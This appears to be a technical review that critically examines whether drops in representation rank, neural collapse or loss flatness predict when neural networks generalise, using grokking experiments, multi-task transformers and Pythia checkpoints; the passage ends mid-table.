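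The penalty's effect can also depend on the network's width. It helped the plain network at every width from 32 to 256, including the two widths at which no baseline run generalised, but it helped the transformer only at the default width of 32. At width 64, all five baseline transformers learned addition, but only two did with the penalty. At width 128, the number fell from five to one. Pushing a network towards fewer dimensions can therefore prevent generalisation as well as speed it up. The target was 4 dimensions at every width, so the restriction was relatively tighter in the wider networks. A wider layer also tends to have more total variance, which makes the penalty stronger at the same λ. Kazanskii suggests retuning the penalty for each width.

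### Whether fewer dimensions cause the speed-up

In the lag analysis, the network generalised soonest with a target of 64, the mildest compression Kazanskii tried. The average onset was 5,900 steps, compared with between 6,600 and 6,900 for targets of 8, 16 and 32. If having fewer dimensions made the network generalise, we might expect the lower targets to help more. The target clearly affected the dimension of the deepest layer, but the accuracy curves hardly differed.

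Kazanskii argues that the exact number of dimensions doesn't matter as long as the network loses its excess directions. That could be right, since a target of 64 may already remove most of what memorisation needs. However, the unpenalised networks also lost half their dimensions by step 19,100 and then took another 264,300 steps to generalise, while penalised networks with a target of 64 generalised 2,200 steps after losing half of theirs. Losing half the dimensions can't explain this difference, although the penalised networks may have gone on to lose many more.

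Kazanskii also argues that the shorter lag shows that collapse and generalisation are more tightly coupled. But the penalty starts at step 2,000 and directly forces the collapse, which came at about step 3,800. If the network generalises by step 7,000 for any reason, the lag can't be much more than 3,000 steps.

A more basic problem is that the penalty measures raw variance, so the network can lower its loss by shrinking its activations without giving up any directions. Suppose a layer has covariance eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the target is two dimensions. The penalty is 2 and the participation ratio is about 2.9. Halving every activation divides the eigenvalues by four, so the penalty falls to 0.5 while the participation ratio stays at 2.9. Kazanskii proves that the penalty controls effective rank, but only if the ratio of the penalty to the total variance is small, and uniform shrinking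 doesn't change that ratio.

The transformer can shrink all the penalised activations in proportion with almost no effect on its answers, because LayerNorm rescales the activations before each part of the network uses them. In the plain network, the penalised activations are outputs of LayerNorm. They can shrink in the same way if LayerNorm includes its usual learned scaling factor. If it does not, each activation vector has a fixed length, but the variance can still fall if the vectors move closer to a common direction. After scaling the vectors to length one, Kazanskii saw the distances between neighbours fall quickly once the penalty started. This was the strongest change, and it could reflect either the vectors moving towards a common direction or the formation of tighter clusters.

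Setting the target to zero would be a simple control. The penalty would then equal the total variance, regardless of the number of dimensions. If the network still generalised at about step 7,000, the speed-up would have little to do with dimensionality. Dividing the original penalty by the total variance would test the effect of dimensionality separately, because shrinking the representations would no longer reduce the penalty.

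### Speed-ups from controlling size

Other experiments show that limiting the size of activations or weights can speed up generalisation without any target for rank. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, used the penalty

L = (‖h‖ − √d)² / d

where ‖h‖ is the length of an activation vector and d is the layer's width. It favours vectors of length √d, whatever their direction. In a plain network learning addition modulo 97, the onset (90% test accuracy) came at epoch 2,460, compared with 15,540 for a weight decay of 0.1. Another table in the paper gives 6,167 for apparently the same penalty, so the speed-up may be closer to 2.5 than to 6.

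Tiwari and colleagues also tried shrinking the activations towards zero, and the network began to generalise at about epoch 15,000. This is no better than with a weight decay of 0.1, but with a weight decay of 0.001 and no penalty, the network did not generalise within 100,000 epochs. Shrinking can therefore help a slow network a great deal. They also report that their own penalty raised the effective rank to 443. This figure can't be right, and so isn't evidence against compression, because they compute the rank from a batch of 256 examples, which limits it to 256.

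The size of the weights has a similar effect. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the norm at ρ times a reference value makes the delay proportional to e^(αρ). Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, cites an α of about 7.5, so a norm 10% higher roughly doubles the delay. In Howe's own transformers, holding the norm at a low value sped up generalisation by a median factor of 8.6. Kazanskii's experiments have no control with a matched weight norm, so a change in norm could explain part of the effect.

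Howe also shows that the content of a representation matters. A loss that pulls representations into groups allowed 22 of 30 networks to generalise when the inputs in each group had the same correct answer, but none of 20 when the groups were random and of the same sizes. The form and strength of the loss were the same, so grouping representations tightly is not enough if the groups are unrelated to the task.

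Generalisation can come quickly even while the rank is high. Mehendale and Chopra found that capping the rank delayed grokking. Their plain network, which had a split first layer and no cap, generalised quickly, and that layer's effective rank was highest when generalisation began. *The Geometric Origin of Grokking* describes a loss that pushes the representations of the input symbols apart, and this loss also makes generalisation more likely.

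In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) forced a transformer's hidden vectors to have length one and made several other changes. All ten modified networks passed 95% test accuracy on addition modulo 113, typically before epoch 1,000, while only two of ten ordinary networks did so within 50,000 epochs. The effective rank of the embedding started near 72 in both groups and was still similar at epoch 1,000, when the modified networks had already generalised. By the end it was 80 in the modified networks and 23 in the ordinary ones, so the embeddings compressed most in a group that had mostly failed to generalise. Hampton and colleagues measured embeddings rather than the hidden activations that Kazanskii penalised, so the activations may still have narrowed in the modified networks.

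## Eight algorithmic tasks, five model sizes and the Pythia language models

Grokking experiments reuse a small, fixed set of training examples. Language models mostly see new data throughout training, but some of their abilities still appear suddenly. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for an early warning of these sudden gains in small transformers trained on a steady supply of new questions. Their representations collapsed within the first few hundred steps, whatever they went on to learn. They learned the harder tasks later, while their representations were spreading out again.

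### Eight tasks at once

Billa trained transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million weights. Each model learned eight tasks at the same time: copying digits, reversing them, sorting numbers, comparing two numbers, parity, addition, multiplication and finding remainders. Every task had three levels of difficulty, such as one-digit to three-digit numbers for addition. This gives 120 combinations of task, level and model size, but Billa counts them as only about 40 independent observations because the levels of a task tend to behave alike.

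Billa saved each model at 206 or 256 checkpoints and measured its accuracy on 1,000 questions per task and level. Billa computed RankMe from the final layer's activations on 200 questions per task.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, counted a task as learned at 10% accuracy. Later versions require at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row. By this standard, the models learned 119 of the 120 combinations, all except two-digit multiplication in the smallest model. The earliest was learned at step 100 and the latest at step 56,000.

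Because the questions are new at each step, the experiment tests when a skill appears, not when a network generalises after memorising its training set. This distinction is less clear for multiplication, because there are only 8,100 different two-digit problems. By step 50,000, a model has seen about 130,000 examples, or each problem about 16 times. The four larger models learned this task between steps 39,000 and 56,000, and could have memorised some of the answers.

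### The collapse at the start of training

RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 steps for all eight tasks at all five sizes, and reached its lowest point by about step 1,000. Averaged over the five sizes, the minimum was 2.1 for remainders (about a fifth to a tenth of the initial value), 3.9 for addition and 5.3 for multiplication.

RankMe then rose again. For addition, it climbed to between 8 and 12 before accuracy reached 50%, and for multiplication it passed 15. The models mostly learned the easy tasks (copying, reversing, comparing, parity and sorting) too early for this recovery to matter, often during the collapse.

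Weight decay can't explain this fall in rank, though it explains much of the early fall in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer. Billa used a weight decay of 0.1 and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, so decay shrinks the initial weights by at most about 1.5% by then.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found a similar collapse without weight decay. They trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17, again with new data at every step. Within about 50 steps, the hidden vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in the same direction). The model also tended to repeat one answer across the output. As it learned the task, the vectors spread out again.

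Larger models also go through this collapse. Gopalani and Hu tested four models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. Similarity started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 early in training. In OLMo-2 7B, another open language model, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also describe a rapid collapse as the first of three phases in pretraining.

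Nearly parallel vectors can lower RankMe even if the representations vary as much as before, because RankMe doesn't subtract the average activation. Suppose the activations vary equally in 20 directions, each with a singular value of 1, and have no component that is the same for every input. RankMe is then 20. Now add a shared component in a new direction, with a singular value of 20. The average cosine similarity becomes

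20² / (20² + 20) ≈ 0.95

and RankMe drops to about 9, although the variation around the average hasn't changed at all. A participation ratio or spectral entropy computed from the covariance, which does subtract the average, would not register this drop.

This may be part of what happens at the start of training. A model that hasn't yet learned to use its input can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common and giving nearly the same output every time. A large shared component would produce such an output. Gopalani and Hu found that the vectors leaving the attention layer grew quickly as they became parallel, which fits this explanation, but they consider the cause of the collapse an open question.

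### Why the first drop can't pick out successful runs

Bayes' rule shows how much a drop should change the odds that a run will succeed:

odds of success after a drop = odds before × P(drop | success) / P(drop | failure)

If every run has the drop, both probabilities are 1 and seeing the drop doesn't change the odds. In Billa's experiment, the smallest model's representations collapsed on every task, including multiplication, but it never reached 50% accuracy on two-digit multiplication. The next model up needed 56,000 steps to do so. Someone who saw the drop at step 200 could not have used it to predict whether or when the model would succeed.

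A rule that stops training soon after the first large fall in RankMe would do even worse. It would end each run by about step 1,000, when none of the five models could yet add two-digit numbers. The first model to reach 50% on that task did so at step 2,600.

Gopalani and Hu's experiments also suggest that a longer collapse signals later learning in this setting. When they multiplied the model's attention to the relevant input positions by 10 from the start of training, the similarity between the vectors peaked at only about 0.6 and the model learned faster. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the vectors stayed nearly parallel for longer and the model learned later. The intervention changed attention directly, so it doesn't show that the collapse itself delays learning. But a model stuck in a low-dimensional state may not have found the relevant inputs yet.

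These models improved as the rank of their representations rose, whereas in a grokking run researchers hope to see rank fall before the network generalises. Anyone using rank to monitor training would therefore need to know which stage a run is in before interpreting a change.

Billa interprets the minimum for remainders differently, suggesting that a RankMe of about 2 reflects the structure of the task, since two directions are enough to place numbers around a circle. The minimum is similar at all five model sizes (standard deviation 0.17), which fits this interpretation. But the models reached it thousands of steps before they could find remainders modulo 7, 11 or 13, so it is weak evidence about the solution they eventually learned. A simpler possibility is that the models gave nearly the same output to every remainder question at that stage.

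### Testing whether rank changes first

In the first version, Billa tested for a "precursor" by comparing changes in RankMe with changes in accuracy. Let ΔRₜ be the change in RankMe at checkpoint t and ΔAₜ the change in accuracy. For each lag ℓ from −20 to 20 checkpoints, the test computes the correlation

r(ℓ) = corr(ΔRₜ, ΔAₜ₊ₗ)

and finds the lag at which it is largest in size, whether positive or negative. RankMe counts as a precursor if that lag is positive, so that rank changes first, and the correlation is above 0.3 in size.

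By this test, RankMe was a precursor in 86% of cases in the smallest model but only 25% in the model with 25 million weights. For hard tasks alone, the rate was between 75 and 100%, depending on model size.

The test shows which curve tends to move first, but it can't predict a jump during training because it needs the complete accuracy curve. It also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a fall in rank before a jump in accuracy counts the same as a rise. The lag is hard to interpret because Billa saved checkpoints every 100 steps at first, every 500 after step 10,000, and every 2,000 after step 50,000. A lead of five checkpoints could therefore mean 500 steps or 10,000.

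The test also cannot link the initial collapse to a task that the model learns much later. The smallest model reached 50% on three-digit addition at step 19,500, more than 100 checkpoints after the collapse, but the test goes back only 20. Any lead it finds on such a task must come mainly from a later change in rank, such as the recovery.

A revised version uses a different rule, counting RankMe as first only if it collapses and recovers before accuracy reaches 50%. Under this rule, RankMe came first in all 14 cases where a model learned the hardest level of a task. On easy tasks, it came first in six of ten cases for the two smallest models and in none of 15 for the three larger ones.

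Billa attributes the failures on easy tasks to the larger models learning most of these tasks within a few hundred steps, which left too few checkpoints to tell which change came first. That is reasonable, but timing also makes the perfect score on hard tasks weaker evidence. The collapse was over by about step 1,000, and no model reached 50% on the hardest level of addition, remainders or multiplication before step 5,700, so almost any change early in training would have come first.

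Comparing RankMe with an alarm that goes off at step 500 in every run shows how easy the rates are to achieve. The table uses the steps at which Billa's models reached 50% accuracy on the hardest level of each task.

| Weights in the model | RankMe came first | Alarm at step 500 came first |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 1.8 million | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 7.4 million | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
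| 25.2 million | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 85 million | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The alarm does better at every model size, even though it measures nothing. An alarm that went off at step 1 would score perfectly. The false-alarm rate is also almost impossible to estimate here, because only one of the 120 combinations failed, and it did so by not learning within 100,000 steps.

The lead also depends on how we measure success. Accuracy counts an answer only if every digit is right, so a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, gives a correct four-digit answer only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The probability the model gives to the correct digits improves earlier and more smoothly. By that measure, the skill appeared 3 to 15 times earlier on average, depending on the task. The signal's lead over this earlier improvement is therefore shorter, and may disappear. Billa mistakenly argues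 the opposite, that the precursor rates are conservative because a signal that comes before the jump in accuracy must come even longer before the improvement in probability.

### Other measures of change

Billa compared RankMe with four other measures in the smallest model. Two describe how varied the gradients are, or how much the directions in which different examples would push the weights differ. The other two are the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, and the local learning coefficient, which estimates the complexity of the loss surface there. The table gives the rates from the revised version with five model sizes.

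| Measure | Came before the skill | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 71% | 1 second |
| Effective rank of the gradients | about 62% | 85 seconds |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | about 50% | 15 seconds |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | 17% | 30 seconds |
| Local learning coefficient | 0% | 11 seconds |

RankMe clearly takes the least compute, but its advantage over the gradient measure may not be real. Its 71% is five cases out of seven, leaving out the multiplication task that the model never learned. Counting that task would make it five out of eight, or 62%, so the two measures may differ only in whether that task is included.

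The Hessian's low score may come from measuring all eight tasks together, which can hide a change in any one of them. A later version of the paper, which adds a sixth model with 151 million weights, computes the Hessian separately for each task. Both the Hessian and the gradient covariance then change first for every hard task in the smallest model, as RankMe does. Billa still prefers RankMe because the other two are noisy. That may be a good reason to use it, but we'd also expect three different measures to share a perfect score if the hard tasks leave plenty of time for something else to change first.

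The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of task and level, and after accuracy in the other. It therefore gives no warning, but it indicates when the skill appears much more closely than a collapse thousands of steps earlier.

Billa also looked for information that the models had but could not yet use. At each checkpoint, he trained a simple classifier to read the next correct symbol from the final layer's activations. On every task, the classifier was more accurate than the model before the model learned the task. Much of this accuracy was already present in untrained networks. In the smallest model, the classifier got 39% of symbols right on multiplication before any training, and 59% just before the model learned the task. The 20-point improvement suggests that useful information does build up before the model learns the task. However,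 the classifier needs correct answers to train on, and one of RankMe's main advantages is that it does not.

### Freezing layers during the collapse

The collapse was usually strongest in the layers nearest the output. To test whether it affects later learning, Billa froze the weights of one layer at a time for the first 1,000 steps. In the smallest model, which has two layers, freezing the second delayed learning of three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the first brought it forward to step 11,500.

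This result seems to support the idea that the output layer has to reorganise first, but other results don't fit. The model learned remainders later whichever layer was frozen, and it learned two-digit multiplication only when its output layer was frozen, at step 84,000. A six-layer model learned addition, remainders and multiplication slightly sooner when either its first or its last layer was frozen.

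Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, because the two versions of the paper list quite different onsets for models of the same size. The smallest model learned two-digit addition at step 7,500 in one version and step 5,700 in the other, and the 25-million-parameter model learned six-bit parity at step 100 in one and step 2,500 in the other. Billa calls the freezing results suggestive in the smallest model and inconclusive in the larger one.

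### What the minimum rank predicts

Although the occurrence of the initial collapse isn't informative, its depth might be. Billa tested whether RankMe at its minimum could predict the order in which a model would learn its tasks. Concordance is the share of task pairs whose order is predicted correctly, and random guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs of tasks | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
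| One easy, one hard | 88% | 93% (65 of 70) |
| Both easy | 27% | 52% (23 of 44) |
| Order reverses between model sizes | 26% | 26% (9 of 35) |

RankMe separates the easy tasks from the hard ones well, but a person could do the same by reading the task descriptions, since few people would expect a model to learn multiplication before copying. The 70 pairs are also less evidence than they seem, because they come from the same 15 pairs of tasks at five model sizes.

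Among the easy tasks, RankMe did worse than guessing in the first version and about as well as guessing in the revised one. Among the hard tasks, it ordered nine of 13 pairs correctly, mostly because multiplication was much slower than the other two.

The most demanding test uses pairs of tasks whose order reverses between models. If one model learns addition before remainders and another does the opposite, the task descriptions can't explain the difference, but a measurement from inside each model might. RankMe predicted the reversal 26% of the time. Billa compares this with 50% and calls it significantly worse than chance. But if a correct prediction means getting the order right in both models, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), almost exactly RankMe's rate. Under either baseline, RankMe didn't help predict which skill a given model would learn next.

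### The Pythia test

Billa then looked for the same pattern in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. Seven sets of prompts covered grammar, word analogies, arithmetic, learning from examples in the prompt, factual recall, logical deduction and general text.

The early collapse appeared again. In the two smaller models, RankMe fell by 50 to 90% on all seven prompt sets, reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256, and then partly recovered. But RankMe did not reliably change before the models' abilities did. In the 160-million-parameter model, it changed after performance did. In the 410-million-parameter model, the results were mixed, and the direction of the relationship differed between prompt sets.

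Billa's explanation is that the small transformers were trained on the same kinds of questions used to measure their rank, while Pythia learned from general text with no boundaries between tasks. Pythia developed arithmetic, grammar and factual recall together, so a change in rank on one set of prompts may not reflect a change in the corresponding ability. Billa predicts that the signal should return in models trained to follow instructions, where the prompt makes the task explicit.

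The prompt sets are also small, with 16 prompts for learning from examples, 26 for logical deduction and 30 for word analogies. If each prompt contributes one activation vector, RankMe can't exceed the number of prompts, so its maximum on the first set is 16 however many directions the model uses. Changing one prompt could noticeably alter the result.

Small samples don't explain every case in which RankMe failed to signal an improvement, however. The arithmetic set has 200 prompts, as many as Billa used to compute RankMe for each task in the small transformers. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, arithmetic improved markedly at about step 65,000, but RankMe for the arithmetic prompts just kept declining gradually, as it did on several other sets, so someone watching only RankMe would have missed the improvement.

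The later version of the paper proposes instead that RankMe gives a warning only for tasks that are hard for the model. The main evidence from Pythia is logical deduction in the 2.8-billion model, where Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps, compared with none on the easier sets. But this is one hard task in one model, and with only 26 prompts, each answer changes the accuracy by almost four percentage points. A long lead is also unsurprising here because the task is learned late in training, which leaves more time for the rank to change first, as in the small transformers.

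## Collapse without generalisation

In the largest Pythia model that Billa tested, arithmetic improved without a matching change in RankMe. A network's representations can also collapse without any generalisation. The clearest example is a control experiment by Truong and colleagues, who trained a plain network and a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 41. Both memorised their training questions within 500 steps, and the transformer generalised at about step 1,600. In the plain network, normalised spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the proposed threshold of 0.609, but test accuracy stayed near zero for the full 80,000 steps.

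If the plain network's last layer is 128 units wide, like the transformer's, its representations fell from about 40 effective dimensions to about 2. This is a much larger fall than in Mehendale and Chopra's non-generalising transformers, where one weight matrix lost 15 to 23% of its rank. A threshold strict enough to prevent the false alarm would have been too strict to predict generalisation in the main experiments, where the transformers still had entropies above 0.55 when they generalised. The control may be a single run, since its description gives no number of seeds.

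### Plain networks that do learn modular addition

Truong and colleagues suggest that the plain network failed because it lacks the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some solutions rather than others. Attention seems to favour the wave patterns that solve modular addition. In the plain network, Fourier alignment never rose above 0.052. They also cite a 2023 report that plain networks do not grok on modular arithmetic at any modulus.

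Other experiments from 2026 contradict the general claim by showing that networks can learn modular addition without attention. All 15 of Mehendale and Chopra's plain networks learned addition modulo 97, as did four of the five trained by Manir and Rupa. Truong's own later study of embedding rank relied mainly on plain networks that generalised on addition modulo 59.

A weaker version of the explanation may still be right. The hidden units in Mehendale and Chopra's network square their inputs, and squaring a sum of two waves produces their product:

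(cos x + cos y)² = cos² x + 2 cos x cos y + cos² y

Adding angles requires such products, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so the network's design makes the wave solution easy to build. The control network may have lacked this advantage, but it may also have had an unsuitable weight decay or too little training data.

The control network may also have needed more time. One of Manir and Rupa's plain networks generalised only at step 212,000. Kazanskii's unpenalised networks took even longer on average, although their participation ratio had halved by about step 19,100. At 80,000 steps, they too would have looked like failures, with perfect training accuracy, collapsed representations and no generalisation. For someone monitoring the control run, the entropy signal was either a false alarm or tens of thousands of steps too early.

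Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy collapse is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation. The control supports only the claim that collapse is not sufficient.

### Neural collapse depends on labels, not inputs

Neural collapse is a more orderly kind of narrowing that often appears when training continues after a classifier has fitted its data. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020. In a network with K classes, it has four parts:

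- The last-layer representations of all training examples in a class gather at one point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally distant from their common centre and from each other.
- The output weights for each class line up with its class mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

Neural collapse does not necessarily produce a low rank, because it spreads the K class means evenly over K − 1 directions. With 41 possible answers and a width of 128, complete neural collapse gives a normalised entropy of log 40 / log 128, or about 0.76. The control network started at this value and fell to 0.15, so it went through a different kind of collapse.

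A network can reach neural collapse without learning anything about unseen data. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explain why with a simplified model. They assume that the earlier layers are flexible enough to give each training example any representation hᵢ. Training then amounts to choosing these vectors, the output weights W and the biases b to minimise

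(1/N) Σᵢ loss(W hᵢ + b, yᵢ) + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) ‖H‖² + (λ_b/2) ‖b‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i, H contains all the vectors hᵢ, and the last three terms play the role of weight decay. The inputs do not appear anywhere in this formula. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all classes are the same size and the layer has more dimensions than there are classes, every local minimum is a state of neural collapse. The proof works equally well if the labels are meaningless.

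They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random one. They trained four-layer plain networks and ResNet-18 image networks of several widths. Wider networks memorised the random labels more completely, and their representations collapsed more. None of the networks could have done better than chance on new photographs, because there was no rule connecting the photographs to their labels.

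Once a ten-class network has collapsed completely, the effective rank of its last-layer training representations is 9, whether the labels were true or random. This measurement therefore can't distinguish a network that generalises from one that has memorised random labels. Earlier layers may be more informative, since Yunis found that the middle layers' weight matrices had a higher effective rank when networks learned random labels than when they learned true ones.

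Even with true labels, the degree of collapse was a poor guide to performance. Zhu and colleagues trained the same image network with three optimisers. All three produced neural collapse, but test accuracy differed noticeably. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), notes that networks can also fall well short of collapse on larger and more complex datasets, even after memorising the training data.

### Training examples collapse but unseen ones don't

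Much of the early work on neural collapse measured it only on training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore defined collapse separately for unseen data. In weak test collapse, every unseen example lands on one of the class points, but not necessarily the right one. In strong test collapse, each lands on the point for its most likely class.

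Strong test collapse would guarantee good predictions, but it is unrealistic. Hui and colleagues' definition requires it at every training-set size, so a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify every other photograph as accurately as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but it does not guarantee any accuracy.

Hui and colleagues trained several kinds of image network on five datasets, until the networks made no training errors and had a loss close to zero. The ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means often became very small for the training images, but it stayed much larger for test images in every combination of network and dataset.

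More training collapse sometimes went with worse generalisation. When Hui and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the networks with more data had tighter clusters of test images but looser clusters of training images. Choosing the network with the most training collapse would have meant choosing one trained on too little data. Hui and colleagues note that this pattern depends on stopping at a finite time, because they expect the training clusters to shrink to points at every dataset size if training continues forever.

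They also found that collapse can discard useful information. Suppose a network learns only to separate odd digits from even ones and maps every image to one of two points. No classifier that uses these points can identify the digit more than 20% of the time, because five digits share each point. In their experiments, networks that had learned two broad classes did worse on finer distinctions when fine-tuned from a more collapsed checkpoint.

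*Memorization-Dilation* (2022) likewise recommends measuring collapse on unseen data when some training labels are wrong. The recommendation is sensible, but measuring how tightly unseen examples cluster by class requires their labels. Anyone with those labels can measure test accuracy directly, so the approach loses one of the main advantages of a rank-based signal.

### Clustering during memorisation

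None of these experiments was designed to compare the timing of collapse with a delayed jump in generalisation. Han, Adilova and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with half of the questions, a weight decay of 1.0 and three seeds. To track neural collapse, they computed

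NCC = Σ_{c≠c′} (V_c + V_c′) / (2 ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

where μ_c is the mean representation of the training examples in class c, and V_c is their spread around it. A low value means that the classes form tight clusters far from each other.

The clustering measure started falling while the network was still memorising its training questions, then dropped sharply when the network generalised. The early fall would have been a poor sign that generalisation was coming, because it happened during memorisation, which the training accuracy already shows.

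Han and colleagues found a closer match with relative flatness. This measures how sharply the training loss rises when the last-layer weights change, adjusted for the size of those weights. A lower value means a flatter solution. For one example with representation z, they compute it as

κ = ‖W‖² ‖z‖² (1 − Σ_c p_c²)

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. The last factor is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of its answer. In the transformer, κ stayed high throughout memorisation and fell only when generalisation began. They conclude that flatness "consistently predicts" generalisation. But since κ never fell before generalisation started, it could only have confirmed that the jump was under way.

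### Preventing the clusters from forming

To find out whether a network needs clusters, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that rewards it for keeping the classes loosely clustered:

total loss = classification loss − 0.001 × NCC

When training discouraged collapse, the clustering measure fell briefly and then rose steadily over 250 epochs and three seeds. Validation accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training, which reached roughly 78%. The paper's abstract says networks encouraged to collapse generalise just as well, but the experiments compare only ordinary training with training that discourages collapse.

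The result is good evidence that an image network can do reasonably well without tight clusters. But this network does not generalise late, so the experiment doesn't test whether clustering is necessary for grokking. The measure also adds up a ratio for every pair of classes, so a few pairs of nearby class means can make it large while other classes stay tightly clustered. Han and colleagues found that the angles between class means changed considerably, as we'd expect if the network had moved the means rather than only spreading out each class.

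Third, the penalty worked only over a narrow range of strengths. At ten times the main strength, training became unstable and validation accuracy stayed below 60%. At a tenth of the main strength, the penalty did almost nothing. When Han and colleagues added data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images) and used a ResNet better suited to small images, validation accuracy reached 94%, but the main strength no longer prevented clustering. They therefore didn't show that the more accurate network can generalise without clustering.

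Penalising flatness had a larger effect. With a penalty that favoured sharp solutions, the CIFAR-10 network still fitted its training data, but validation accuracy was only about 60%. Accuracy rose to about 78% after Han and colleagues removed the penalty at epoch 200, but they also raised the learning rate and added weight decay at that point, which may have contributed to the recovery. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the solution remained sharp but validation accuracy was only slightly below normal. This result makes it hard to accept the claim in the paper's title that flatness is necessary.

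Flatness isn't sufficient for generalisation either. Han and colleagues prove that a network in complete neural collapse keeps getting flatter as its output weights grow and its predictions become more certain. The proof concerns only training data, so it should also apply to a network that has collapsed on random labels. They acknowledge that neither flatness nor collapse helps unless the training representations resemble those of unseen data.

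### The case for within-class variance

Sakamoto and Sato (2025) argue in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (ICLR 2026) that a network generalises late because the representations within each class are slow to contract.

Their argument starts with a bound on test error. Consider examples of one class and the boundary that separates it from another class. Let m be the distance from the class mean to the boundary if the mean is on the correct side, and zero otherwise. Let v be the variance of unseen examples around the mean. After rescaling so that the longest representation has length one, the probability that an example falls on the wrong side is at most

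v / (v + m²)

If m is 0.3, reducing the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to 10%. The total error for examples of this class is at most the sum of the limits for all the other classes.

Sakamoto and Sato then use a theoretical model to explain the delay. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a network can fit its training data in a time proportional to 1/η, but the contraction takes a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). Reducing the weight decay tenfold therefore makes the contraction take about ten times as long without delaying memorisation. The contraction is slow because weight decay only gradually balances the last two weight matrices. Once they are balanced, the representations become as neatly grouped as the outputs.

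They tested this with four-layer plain networks, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with initial weights eight times the usual size. Across several levels of weight decay, with five seeds each, the variance of the training representations fell as test accuracy rose, rather than when the network fitted its training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images. The paper doesn't report that the variance fell before accuracy rose, so it doesn't show that the fall could have predicted the rise.

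The theory also doesn't guarantee that a contraction seen in the training data extends to unseen data. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the difference between the variance on training data and on unseen data is small if there are enough training examples, but here there were only about 100 images per digit. With so few, one term of their bound on this difference is above 2 at 95% confidence. The rescaled variance can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. The evidence that the contraction extends to unseen data comes from the experiments.

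### How far the two accounts conflict

Sakamoto and Sato argue that their results are consistent with those of Han and colleagues because NCC falls both when the classes become tighter and when their means move apart. The means move apart as the network fits its training data. For example, if the distance between two class means triples while the spread within each class stays the same, the pair's contribution to NCC falls to a ninth of its earlier value. In the same example, Sakamoto and Sato's rescaled variance doesn't change if the longest representation keeps its length.

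This could explain why Han and colleagues saw an early fall, but measuring both quantities in the same run would be a better test. The two groups also studied different tasks. Sakamoto and Sato leave out modular arithmetic because they consider it closer to regression, where the outputs have a natural order. This reason is strange, since the networks in these experiments choose among separate symbols and receive no information about their order. Sakamoto and Sato's explanation is therefore untested on the task behind most of the claims about entropy and rank.

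Sakamoto and Sato's bound shows that low variance can guarantee a low error, but a network with high variance may still classify nearly everything correctly. The accuracy of the ResNet-18 with loose clusters is therefore compatible with the bound, and the bound can't show that contraction is necessary for generalisation.

Collapse on random labels doesn't contradict either account. Han and colleagues can explain the failure to generalise by the difference between the representations of training and unseen examples. Under Sakamoto and Sato's bound, low variance would not guarantee a low error, because the class means of unseen examples would not lie far enough on the correct side of the boundaries.

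Sakamoto and Sato's other experiments show that it would be hard to choose a measure in advance. In a small transformer trained on the digit images, the rescaled variance did not track test accuracy. Accuracy instead improved along with the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. They explain that the class means were not yet far enough apart for low variance to help. This is plausible, but someone monitoring a new architecture would not know which measure to trust without looking at test accuracy.

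### Unseen questions on the wrong class points

Han and colleagues note that a network could collapse its training data perfectly and still assign test examples to the wrong clusters. To see how this affects the rank, suppose a network adds two numbers modulo 5. There are 25 possible questions, five for each answer. The network trains on two questions per answer, leaving three unseen. Its representations have only two active dimensions, and the five answers correspond to five evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one.

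Network A maps every question to the point for its correct answer. Network B does the same for the training questions, but maps each unseen question to the next point around the circle. For example, if 1 + 2 is unseen, network B maps it to the point for 4 and outputs 4.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
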